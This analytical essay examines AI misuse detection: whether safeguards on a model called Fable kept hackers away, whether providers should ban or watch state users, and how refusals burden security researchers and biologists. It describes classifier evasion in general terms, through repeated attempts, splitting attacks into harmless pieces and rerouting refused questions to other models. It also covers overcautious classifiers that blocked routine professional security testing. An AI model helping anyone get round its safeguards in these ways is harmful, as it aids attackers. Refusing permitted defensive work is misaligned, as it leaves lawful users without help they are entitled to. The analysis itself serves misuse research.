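Anthropic's cases include roughly one notable hacking operation a month. If a quarter of the groups behind these operations had switched to Fable as soon as it returned, Anthropic would find an average of 0.5 cases involving Fable in two months, and would have about a 60% chance of finding none. The short time since Fable's return could easily explain why none of the published operations involve it.

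Chance alone is unlikely to explain a complete absence of malicious users on Fable. The 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's earlier dataset average about 70 a month. If Fable had attracted detectable malicious users at just 5% of that rate, Anthropic could expect to find about seven in two months, and the chance of finding none would be around one in a thousand. So if Anthropic found no malicious hackers of any kind on Fable, either the safeguards kept them away or Anthropic failed to notice them.

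Good evidence suggests that the safeguards made a difference. SecurityWeek reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on every kind of forbidden request. Zhipu gave up despite having plenty of accounts and a strong commercial motive. But the safeguards may be less effective against a hacker, who may need only one good answer, because Zhipu needed a large supply of them for training.

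The bypass that led to the export controls also shows that 1,000 hours of testing can miss a serious flaw. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt were independent, a hacker might need a hundred or more attempts to get through once. Software could make those quickly, though so many blocked requests from one account should attract attention.

Undetected misuse is hardest to rule out among the most skilled users, because someone who splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces hides it from both the classifier and Anthropic's investigators. Misuse is especially hard to detect among customers whose conversations Anthropic doesn't keep. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that a system for finding misuse spread across many requests from these customers only entered public testing in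 November.

The safeguards probably deterred or stopped most casual and moderately skilled hackers. Anthropic's finding is much weaker evidence about a careful intelligence service, which would be the least likely to appear in Anthropic's records whether or not the safeguards worked against it.

### Ban at once or watch first?

A provider that discovers a state user has to decide whether to close the account immediately. It should weigh the fact that it now knows every further answer may help the user harm someone. Waiting can also make the ban less useful. Mali's surveillance platform and the Yemeni engineers' offline toolkit continued to work after Anthropic banned their makers, so an earlier ban would have left the makers with less working software.

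A provider has reason to wait before banning users, because once banned, they know they have been caught. They may come back better hidden or move to a model on their own computers, where no provider can see them. By watching them first, the provider may find their other accounts, identify victims and learn what they intend to do.

The Takaichi case supports this argument. If OpenAI had closed the account when ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign, it would never have seen the status reports, which referred to more than 100 tactics against critics of the Chinese government. On one occasion, operators posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. On another, they forged American court documents to try to get a social media account removed. OpenAI could match some of the claims to online activity, including a website it had already linked to a Chinese influence network in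 2024. OpenAI doesn't say whether it left the account open on purpose.

Vu and colleagues describe how the Dutch police deliberately used this approach, secretly monitoring Hansa, an illegal online market, while users arrived from a rival market that the authorities had just closed. They also note that such operations raise legal and ethical questions, including about entrapment. An AI company that did the same would have an additional problem, because its own model would be doing some of the work.

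A ban doesn't always end observation. Anthropic learned more about the virology platform, including how it rerouted forbidden questions, but only because the platform's operator returned to Claude after the ban.

The company can also limit an account without closing it, which reduces the help it gives the user while keeping much of the benefit of watching them. OpenAI lists smaller usage quotas, repeated identity checks and less capable access among its options. The bird flu researcher was already in a similar position, since the classifiers kept the dangerous work on weak models while Anthropic could still read the messages.

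A long wait before banning accounts is hard to justify during an active intrusion. Anthropic's response to GTG-1002 was a reasonable compromise because it banned accounts while still mapping the operation. Leaving an account open to watch it makes more sense when the user is mostly polishing reports about work that will happen anyway. Even then, the provider can't assume the paperwork is harmless, because a police report may name someone the authorities want to detain.

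### What the reports give victims and governments

Observing misuse prevents harm only if someone acts on what they find. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and publicly reported more than 40 networks. Its reports on Chinese influence operations let social media companies and independent researchers search for the same hashtags, images and accounts.

Anthropic's 2026 report is more useful to potential victims than its report on GTG-1002, which critics faulted for leaving out technical evidence. The 2026 report provides indicators of compromise for several operations, including GTG-20006, and names the Russian group's malware. Anthropic also contacted victims after a series of data thefts by criminals it linked to the ShinyHunters group.

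Governments can learn about research they might otherwise miss. The virology case showed them that a military institute was involved in gain-of-function work and that scientists there wanted American models. Anthropic argues that AI companies can see some threats that governments and international organisations can't. This is plausible, though an intelligence agency that already knew about the research wouldn't disclose that.

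Most of this sharing is voluntary, and the companies seldom say what the recipients did with the information. Speed matters because a warning about stolen passwords is much less useful once the hackers have copied the victim's email. OpenAI has in effect admitted that the existing arrangements are too slow by calling for faster exchanges between AI companies and a government-led centre that would share threats in real time.

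### The cost to defenders and researchers

Security professionals often do what hackers do, because they test a company's defences by trying to break them. SecurityBrief UK reports that many of the actions Fable blocked were part of routine professional testing. Anthropic had deliberately given Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so its classifiers also blocked harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones.

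These refusals have since become less common. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than the previous model in early tests. Anthropic says the new model's safeguards are just as strong. If both claims are right, more than half of the requests the previous model blocked were probably harmless.

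Trusted access helps some of the remaining lawful users more than others. A large security company can apply for any of Anthropic's three tiers, but Anthropic currently offers individual researchers only the one called Defense. People on the free plan can't apply. Independent researchers find flaws in software that nobody pays them to protect, so refusing them access can leave those flaws for hackers to find.

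Biologists face a similar problem. Chikungunya has no licensed treatment, and a scientist developing one may need to ask some of the same questions as someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. The virology platform automatically sent refused questions to another model, while a university researcher who follows the rules may spend weeks applying for access or give up on using AI for that part of the work.

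These harms can cancel out the benefit of a restriction. In the invented hacking example, refusing defenders led to one extra break-in a year. If it led to three, the restriction would go from preventing a net 1.6 break-ins a year to causing a net 0.4. With 55% less harm from refusals, it would again prevent about 1.25, even if it blocked no more hackers.
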